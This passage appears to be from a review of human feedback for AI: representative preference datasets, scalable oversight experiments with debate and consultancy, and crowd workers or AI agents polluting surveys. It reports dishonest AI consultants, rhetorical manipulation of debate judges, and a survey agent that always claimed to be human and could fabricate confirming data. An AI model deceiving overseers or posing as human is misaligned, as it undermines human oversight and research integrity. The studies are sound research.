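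The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four replies in the ordinary way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and even a perfectly representative panel can't show a preference for a kind of reply it never sees. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the 15% to 60%.

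To see whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues built several sets of comparisons from PRISM's prompts. Training on ordinary replies barely moved a model towards any chosen set of values, even when the replies came from 21 different models. When the replies were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred replies and also scored the results, so the experiment shows that uniform replies limit what training can teach, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the new models.

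Meta later released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Of these annotators, 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative, to distinguish them from the more closely matched YouGov samples. The annotators whose choices can train a model are therefore less representative than the YouGov participants, whose responses showed why such data was needed.

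*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers that representative samples had already given to a values survey covering 92 countries, and converted them into about 500,000 synthetic preference comparisons for 20 of those countries. Training on these comparisons brought models up to 27.7% closer to a country's cultural profile than strong alternatives did, and 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found the resulting replies more representative of their national values. However, the survey respondents never saw a chatbot's reply. The comparisons therefore rest on inferences about which reply someone with their values would prefer, and people don't always apply their general values to particular cases predictably.

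AI companies have also asked the public what rules a chatbot should follow, instead of asking them to judge its replies. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Ganguli, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The two models performed about equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding and had similar political leanings, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. That model remained a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

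In OpenAI's pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the participants were not yet representative, but their answers influenced some changes to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. A sample that size is too small to estimate opinion precisely in any one country. If it covered 20 countries equally, each would have about 50 respondents, and an even split in one of them could be off by 14 percentage points. Both studies led to changes in a written policy, which OpenAI still had to train its models to follow.

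### Who should be asked

All these projects started with people a platform or survey company could reach. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with the people an AI system will affect. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several ways to consult them. Developers could select a representative group using the methods for choosing citizens' assemblies. The affected people could also elect representatives, or delegate their votes to someone they trust, who could delegate them again. Small children and animals can't easily state preferences about AI, so they might need people to speak for them.

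By this standard, a census-matched sample can be the wrong group. A homework assistant mainly affects pupils, parents and teachers, and a sample of a country's adults would contain no pupils and relatively few teachers.

Conitzer and colleagues expect wider consultation to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and broader public acceptance. The accuracy claim is the least certain because it depends on the same conditions as Condorcet's argument about majorities.

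Choosing the right people still doesn't settle what they collectively want. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. If the option with the fewest first choices is dropped and its supporters' votes move to their next choice, C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so discarding the narrowest victory makes B the winner. Each option wins under one of the three methods, even though all 23 voters take part every time. The standard way of fitting a reward model also combines people's preferences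 by some rule, but developers seldom present it as one choice among several.

Following people's preferences at all is also open to objection. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that harm them, such as chatbots that seem human, or things that harm others. Jakesch and colleagues suggest a more modest use of public opinion, in which developers have to justify going against a widely held priority. The developer would still make the decision, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects, so the public would not have authority in Coyne's sense.

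## Crowd workers as stand-ins for overseers who know less than the AI

In experiments on scalable oversight, crowd workers stand in for future experts who may have to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers cannot test this situation directly, because if no human knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether the expert got it right. They therefore use a worker without special knowledge in place of the expert, and a current model in place of a stronger one.

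Ajeya Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021 and called them "sandwiching" because the model's ability falls between that of the workers and that of the experts who check the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or medical texts, and doctors check the results only at the end. If laypeople could find a method that reliably works, doctors might be able to use it on a model that surpasses them.

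The substitution works only if the workers lack knowledge that the model has, in roughly the way those future experts will. The workers must also be about as skilled as the experts at questioning a model and weighing its arguments, try as hard, and have enough time for the difficulty of the question. Breaking these assumptions can bias a result either way. If workers rush, a good method can look useless, while a weak method can look good if a single quotation is enough to fill the gap in their knowledge.

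### Ten participants and two exclusions

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version of the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The supplier Surge AI found ten participants and paid them at least $20 an hour. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in school, university and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories are about 5,000 words and take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

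Each group answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot and then 100 others without it. An answer key replaced the experts. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not do, but their accuracy hardly improved as they went along.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
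| Chatbot alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants' averages cover only eight of the ten people. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each task for doing too well unaided, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. If we put them back, the unaided averages become

$$\frac{4 \times 57.2 + 84}{5} = 62.6\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{4 \times 48.6 + 89}{5} = 56.7\%$$

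This correction doesn't overturn the finding that the chatbot helped people. On MMLU, the other four gained 18.2 points on average, so the fifth would have had to fall by 73 points with the chatbot's help, from 84% to 11%, to cancel their gains. But the correction does weaken the claim that MMLU suited the design. All five people together did better on it than the chatbot did when asked directly, and came within three points of its best result, so the model was hardly better than they were.

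There is a good case for excluding the two participants. The experiment was about people who know less than the model, and someone who scores 84% alone does not know less than a model that scores 66%. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but their dealings with the two suggested that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

The researchers biased the unaided baseline downward by excluding people based on the same answers that supplied it. A short separate test with a cutoff fixed in advance would have avoided this. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge a "real but unavoidable selection effect", and add that dropping such people makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot does not help. Recruiting people online also doesn't guarantee that they know less than the model, since two out of ten recruits outperformed it.

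### Knowing when to defer

A team that beats both its members need not be any good at oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that some of Bowman's participants simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. If someone knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $m$ of the rest, this strategy gives an accuracy of

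$$k + (1-k)m$$

Unaided participants scored 57.2% on MMLU, as we would expect if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. If they accepted the chatbot's answer whenever they would otherwise have guessed, and it was right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%. Participants with the chatbot actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the chatbot was probably worse on questions that people found hard. But participants could have scored close to 75.4% without catching any of the chatbot's false claims.

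On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score, so participants there probably did add something. Several asked the chatbot for quotations and then searched the story to check them.

Transcripts from the MMLU task fit the simpler explanation. Recchia and colleagues found that participants who exchanged more than one turn with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer because the questions were harder. The strategy helps less as models improve. Knowing 43% of the answers raises accuracy by about 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but by only about two points when it is right 95% of the time.

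Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which workers' own knowledge would be of little use. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model's answer was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

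In the first experiment, 192 Prolific workers each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. The model's initial answer was wrong on 192 questions, and the workers got 72 of those right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also went against the model on about 100 of the 576 questions where it was right. The half of the workers who first read an argument for each answer did better than the others where the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

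Workers spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources, so lack of time or effort might explain the result. The second experiment largely dealt with that objection. Its participants were 106 British freelancers from Upwork who had done well on a trial version. They each answered 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 per question, and were supposed to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received an AI-written list of points to check.

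The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Experts had judged that, for each wrong answer, at least one point on the list was likely to help a layperson find the error. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The freelancers may not all have made a full effort, because the rules allowed substitutes and at least one freelancer passed the work to someone else. Still, hundreds of hours of paid research produced no better scores than simply accepting the model's answers, which were right three-quarters of the time.

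### Debate, from Mechanical Turk to trained judges

Debate is a more ambitious way to help the overseer, because each AI debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method, first proposed in 2018, depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned at random. A judge who always trusts such a consultant is right half the time. In Recchia's version, called open consultancy, the model argued for the answer it had selected, so trusting it led to the right answer much more often.

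Four early studies used two-answer questions about QuALITY stories, which makes them easier to compare. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds with each story and paid them 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a right answer. Freelance writers had prepared an argument for each answer and picked quotations to support it. Workers did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help further. A quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

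One possible explanation was that the two arguments never responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and extended the time limit to five minutes. They also chose the judges more carefully, hiring 32 people on Upwork and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining when unsure, the arguments still made no clear difference.

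The speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded would have been an ideal recruit for this study, which also allowed five minutes with a QuALITY story. Bowman and colleagues wanted to be sure that participants needed help, whereas the debate researchers wanted judges who could make good use of it. Both aims are reasonable, but they lead researchers to choose very different people as "non-experts".

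In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges altogether. Two human debaters who had read it argued over several rounds and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. All 19 participants were New York University employees rather than crowd workers, and they served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument.

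Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models and went back to paid workers as judges. They recruited 30 through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. After training them, they kept 21, selected for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They didn't select for correct answers, because an overseer of a superhuman system would have no answer key. Judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

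| Study | Pool | Selection | Debaters | What judges saw of the story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Attention checks | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 32 Upwork freelancers | Best 16 in a pilot | Freelance writers | All of it, for five minutes | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without |
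| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Mostly experienced debaters | The same people | Verified quotations | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 Pareto workers | Trained, best 21 kept | AI models | Verified quotations | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

*All four studies used questions about QuALITY stories.*

### Better judges or an easier test for debate

The results improve as the judges become more skilled, and skill is at least part of the reason. Half of Michael and colleagues' judges were right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. Judges' lapses contributed to many of the 24 or so wrong verdicts. In 38% of these verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

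But skilled judges gave debate an advantage only when the debaters were good enough. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, judges from the same pool were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 offered fewer quotations and often repeated earlier ones. It was also bad at deception, so judges did better against a dishonest AI consultant than a dishonest human one. Even in the human debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the cases that judges got wrong.

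The information gap probably explains most of the difference between the first two studies and the last two. Judges who could read the story for five minutes were right about 75% of the time without any arguments, which left the debaters little to add. Judges who could not see the story started much lower. Khan and colleagues also used an AI model as the judge, and debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%. The human judges in that study were more accurate than the AI judge both with and without debate, but their accuracy rose by the same 28 points.

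Some of that gain must come from the quotations, which helped even the hurried Mechanical Turk workers. But quotations alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants could also quote the story, and Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted slightly more per round than the debaters did. Debate more likely did better because a dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage, while in a debate the opponent will usually supply it.

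None of these studies had ordinary and selected workers judge the same debates, so nobody can say how many of the 88 points would remain with ordinary workers as judges. Reading comprehension is also an unusually favourable task for debate. The verified quotations prevented debaters from making up evidence, and Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

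### Judges who start with an opinion

Almost nobody has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, but overseers in real jobs will often have one about the question they are judging, or about how far to trust the system. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Prolific workers about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block particles. The AI advisers, all GPT-4o, could cite reference sources.

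| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but about half of that gap is due to consultancy making those judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. People inclined to distrust official claims may also be slower to believe a lone adviser, which helps when the adviser is wrong half the time.

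The study is a weaker test than it seems of whether debate can overcome stubborn opinions. Sceptics' initial answers were only two to four points less accurate than those of mainstream judges, so their general beliefs had little effect on how they judged these particular claims, and debate had little bias to correct.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) linked the general belief more closely to the specific question. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the US regulated them. The researchers recruited 507 Prolific workers, about half of whom started with the wrong general belief about their topic. In the main condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the same question before and after. Accuracy rose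 from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's unusually low start exaggerates the improvement. It started at 41%, when we would expect about 50% with two options and evenly divided beliefs. If some judges were guessing and guessed again, a group that started low by bad luck would tend to rise toward 50% without learning anything. The percentages also suggest that the group had only about 92 people, so random guessing could have produced the final 57.6%.

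Another group read debates in the same way and then discussed them. Its accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That gain isn't significant by itself after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups together were right 61.3% of the time, which would be very unlikely if all of these roughly 220 people were guessing. Debate therefore seems to help people with mistaken beliefs, although almost four in ten judges still had the wrong answer after reading one. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so a few of those "wrong" answers might be right.

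The gain also seemed to carry over to related questions. In another condition, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as judges asked about the debated claim. But this too was not significantly better than chance.

### Panels of debate judges

Overseers can work with others. Carro and colleagues had small groups of judges discuss the debate with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite answers, and accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

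Voting did better. The researchers grouped existing judgements into panels and calculated what each panel would have decided. After the debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. With votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence, panels were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Because these panels reuse the individual judgements, they don't independently confirm that debate works. They also don't suggest that groups have any special wisdom, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 66% of the time.

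Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they supplied only 28% of the judgements. Confidence can still be much too high. In Bowman's experiment, the combined vote on MMLU often reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but was right in only 81% of those cases.

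### Rhetoric that moves a verdict

If judges respond to style, a debater can win without better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 Prolific workers read an AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four tactics: anchoring readers on early information, adding length, including logical fallacies, or using impressive jargon. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

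Overall, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. They would therefore raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. The estimated effects of individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Added length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing was not necessarily being irrational.

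Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they rewrote the rest until they met this condition. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that had already worked on an AI. Jargon or padding picked at random would probably have less effect. The filter is still fairly realistic for oversight, because a debater trained to win would also keep tactics that had worked on earlier judges.

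The experiment was less realistic in another way, because the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so if a rewritten argument contained a new fallacy, the rebuttal could not address it. Exposing such faults is the main reason to have a debate. The experiment therefore shows that judges often fail to discount rhetoric by themselves, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would fall for it after a good opponent had explained the trick.

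Recognising the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But those 88 may have been more careful readers, or they may have named the side they already disbelieved, since they were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict.

Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because some culprits were easier to identify than others. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the positions of the answers and having both debaters write at the same time.

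### From paid workers to professional overseers

Unlike these workers, professional overseers could get weeks of training, look up sources and refuse to decide after one round, and they might lose their jobs for carelessness. These differences would probably prevent many of the lapses in Michael and colleagues' debates. They would help less with weaknesses that persist despite expertise, such as anchoring. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained courtroom judges were also prone to it.

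A lawyer would have done far better than Recchia's freelancers on the contract-law questions, but a lawyer who can answer them no longer knows less than the model. The proper counterpart to the freelancers is a lawyer facing a question that lawyers can't answer. These experiments don't show how that lawyer would do, and the model in that case would be stronger too. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the stronger partner, the teams typically did worse than the AI alone, and this is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

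Accuracy figures such as 88% or 58% therefore don't predict how accurate professionals would be. Comparisons between methods are more useful, because the same sort of judge used both. But these comparisons can also depend on who is judging. Debate's lead over consultancy was three times as large for Rahman's mainstream judges as for the sceptics. Judges have repeatedly done better with debate than with a single, possibly dishonest adviser, which is a fair reason to give professional reviewers an opposing argument with quotations they can check. These results don't give us reason to expect that debate would also beat a single adviser that is usually right.

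Trends are even more informative, since the main worry is what happens as models improve. Khan and colleagues found that the judge reached the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. This is encouraging for debate, but the judge was an AI model, and the debaters had not been trained to deceive. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate after a model had been trained to win approval, so results from untrained debaters may be too optimistic.

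Disappointing results also need careful interpretation. The Mechanical Turk workers did not benefit from arguments in 90 seconds, but this is weak evidence against debate because more time and a back-and-forth exchange might have helped. It is harder to dismiss the finding that freelancers did not beat GPT-4 after 20 minutes of research. Researchers who expect professionals to succeed with the same method should name the advantage they think would matter and test it. For example, they could give the same debates to ordinary workers, workers with several weeks of training, and professionals from a neighbouring field, such as tax lawyers judging questions of evidence law. If only the professionals improved, their knowledge would be the likely reason. If the trained workers did equally well, crowd workers could remain adequate stand-ins, provided researchers paid for the training.

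## AI use by workers and AI in place of workers

In the studies described so far, researchers could mostly assume that a person did the judging. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, workers have been able to pass the task to a chatbot, and researchers usually see only the submitted answer.

Workers differ in how much they rely on AI. One may choose between two replies herself and use a chatbot only to correct the grammar of her written comment. Another may paste both replies into the chatbot and click whichever one it recommends, leaving the judgement to the AI. In the extreme case, an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, completes the task under a worker's account without anyone reading it. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) treat these as points on a continuum in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. A worker who changes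 her mind about a reply after asking a chatbot to explain a medical term falls between the extremes.

### What happens to the preference data

Polishing text with a language model does little harm to a preference label, because the worker still makes the choice. It matters more when developers train on what workers write, such as example answers or reasons for a choice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning.

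Handing over the judgement is worse, partly because many workers may consult the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 workers contribute equally to a dataset, and 300 of them click whatever one popular chatbot recommends. If it gives them all the same advice, those 300 amount to a single worker who supplied 30% of the labels, and the effective number of workers falls from 1,000 to

$$\frac{1}{0.3^2 + 700 \times 0.001^2} \approx 11$$

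If people choose the longer reply 60% of the time, a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the dataset will show 66%. Buying more labels from the same mix of workers won't correct this. The usual checks would make this dataset look better than one labelled only by people, because workers who share a chatbot agree with one another and probably answer repeated items consistently. An algorithm like Dawid and Skene's, which gives more weight to workers who agree, may even favour the chatbot users.

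A reward model fitted to these labels partly learns the chatbot's preferences, though the developer will describe the result as human feedback. If workers consult the newly trained model in the next round, its preferences will influence the next model too. The chatbot's influence can fade over successive rounds. If each new model simply matched its labels, the 700 unaided workers would pull the preference for length back from 80% to 66%, then 62%, and eventually 60%. But training a model to maximise reward can exaggerate the preferences in the labels. If it doubled their distance from 50% each time, the models would settle at 85%, compared with 70% if nobody consulted them. These figures are invented. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research on training with AI output, which can make later models less varied, but that research concerns text rather than preference labels.

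AI agents can increase the number of automated responses, since one operator can run several accounts. They also ruin experiments about human limits. If a study gives lay judges 90 seconds with a 5,000-word story, answers from a program that can read the whole story in that time provide no evidence about those judges.

Rilla and colleagues warn that honest participants who expect to meet a machine in a study may trust or cooperate differently even when no machine is present.

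### From pasted summaries to automated respondents

The first well-known estimate came from Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model (cited in Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*). In the group's later work, up to 24% of workers used one even after the researchers asked them not to. Chatbots are very good at summarising, so these rates may be higher than for other tasks.

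Researchers then turned to AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It always said it was human when asked directly. It also gave coherent answers on rating scales, and could guess what a researcher hoped to find and produce data that confirmed it. The test did not measure how many such agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter, and two of the letter's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

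Xu and Malkin measured actual AI use in July and August 2025 with a short survey about privacy and drones. They suspected AI use if a participant copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. By these criteria, 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants had used AI. With only 50 people, the true figure for Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. The 49 Mechanical Turk participants may not have been 49 separate people, because 40.8% of them had closely related internet addresses.

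Two larger studies looked for AI agents. One, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), gave the same survey to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. The researchers selected five tests that people rarely failed but agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one. Online, the rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% for workers recruited from Mechanical Turk through another company. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been human, since someone who looks up an answer and pastes it in can also fail.

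*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It reports that AI agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the other nine platforms. The automated respondents it found gave poor answers, more like those of older scripts than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. Prolific benefits from the result, but Zhang and colleagues' independent audit also put Prolific lowest.

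There are at least three estimates of AI use by Mechanical Turk workers, ranging from 11% to 84%. They are compatible because the lowest counts only suspected automation, while the highest includes anyone who seems to have had help with a written answer.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. A researcher could be counted among the 44 after noticing a single case, and others may have missed many, so the figure doesn't measure how often workers used AI. Researchers with over five years' experience were more likely to report AI-written answers (60%). Six of the 44 kept these answers in their data without any special treatment. Of the 100 researchers, 38 collected answers for purposes that included training machine-learning models, so some AI-written text has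 probably been used to train models as if people had written it.

### Clicks leave less to detect

The estimates by Veselovsky and by Xu and Malkin, and the survey of researchers, all concern free text. A preference comparison may consist of one click, which has none of the odd phrases or signs of pasting that can reveal AI use in a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test analysed typing, so it would not work on a task that involves no typing. Tests for automated browsing still work on clicks, but they don't detect a person who reads a chatbot's advice on a phone and then clicks by hand.

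Xu and Malkin's results suggest that people who use AI to write their text answers often don't use it for multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although three current chatbots all answered it correctly. The suspected users had probably pasted in AI text for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. They also answered six of nine opinion questions differently from other people. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces. Careless clicking could explain these differences as well as a chatbot's opinions could.

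In Zhang and colleagues' audit, respondents who failed the AI tests rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did, averaging 2.47 against 1.04. Removing them from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the average among people tested in person. Suspect respondents can therefore shift a rating, but they may have chosen their ratings themselves, since people who use AI in surveys would naturally defend it.

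Workers may be more tempted to use AI for preference labelling than for opinion questions. Clicking at random is faster than asking a chatbot, but it fails gold questions, and workers who earn a bonus for accuracy have a good reason to ask one. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned experiment with about 3,000 people that varies base pay and bonuses and includes data labelling tasks. The experiment should give more direct evidence about AI use in labelling than a survey about drones can.

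In principle, researchers could detect workers who copy a chatbot by comparing their choices with the chatbot's. Suppose honest workers match the chatbot on 65% of comparisons and copiers match on 95%. Flagging everyone who matches on at least 43 of 50 comparisons would catch nearly all the copiers and about one honest worker in a thousand. But an honest worker who tends to agree with the chatbot on 85% of comparisons would be flagged about half the time. Removing such workers would bias the data against their views. The method also works only if the researchers guess which chatbot the copiers used.

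### Countermeasures and their cost to honest workers

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. The block also inconveniences honest people who draft their answers elsewhere.

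Reading answers for signs of AI is unreliable. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested four language models on picking out AI-written answers from surveys, including some completed before ChatGPT existed. Any answer flagged in those older surveys was a false alarm. The paper also tested comparing answers with typical AI responses to the same questions and flagging only near-copies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested a harder case, in which an AI agent imitated one respondent throughout a survey. Its detector uses patterns across all of a person's written answers, such as suspiciously similar lengths.

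Other checks rely on abilities that differ between people and software. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online respondents, AI agents and people in a laboratory. In its video check, respondents type four numbers that appear one after another in a short clip (Survey Data Quality Lab, *Data Quality Hub*). *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), a paper on contract law, cites pass rates of 98% for Prolific respondents and 17% for 240 agent runs. The table compares these methods with Zhang and colleagues' five combined tests.

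| Method | AI use caught | Honest people wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model whether an answer is AI-written | Unknown | 6% to 42% of answers, depending on the model |
| Flagging near-copies of typical AI answers | Unknown, but only 2.1% of newer answers flagged | 0.2% of answers |
| Comparing all of one person's written answers | 28% of imitating agents | 5% |
| Video check | 83% of agent runs | At most 2% |
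| Five tests combined | Every agent working alone, except one built with knowledge of the tests; 67% to 100% of agents with human help | 2.4% |

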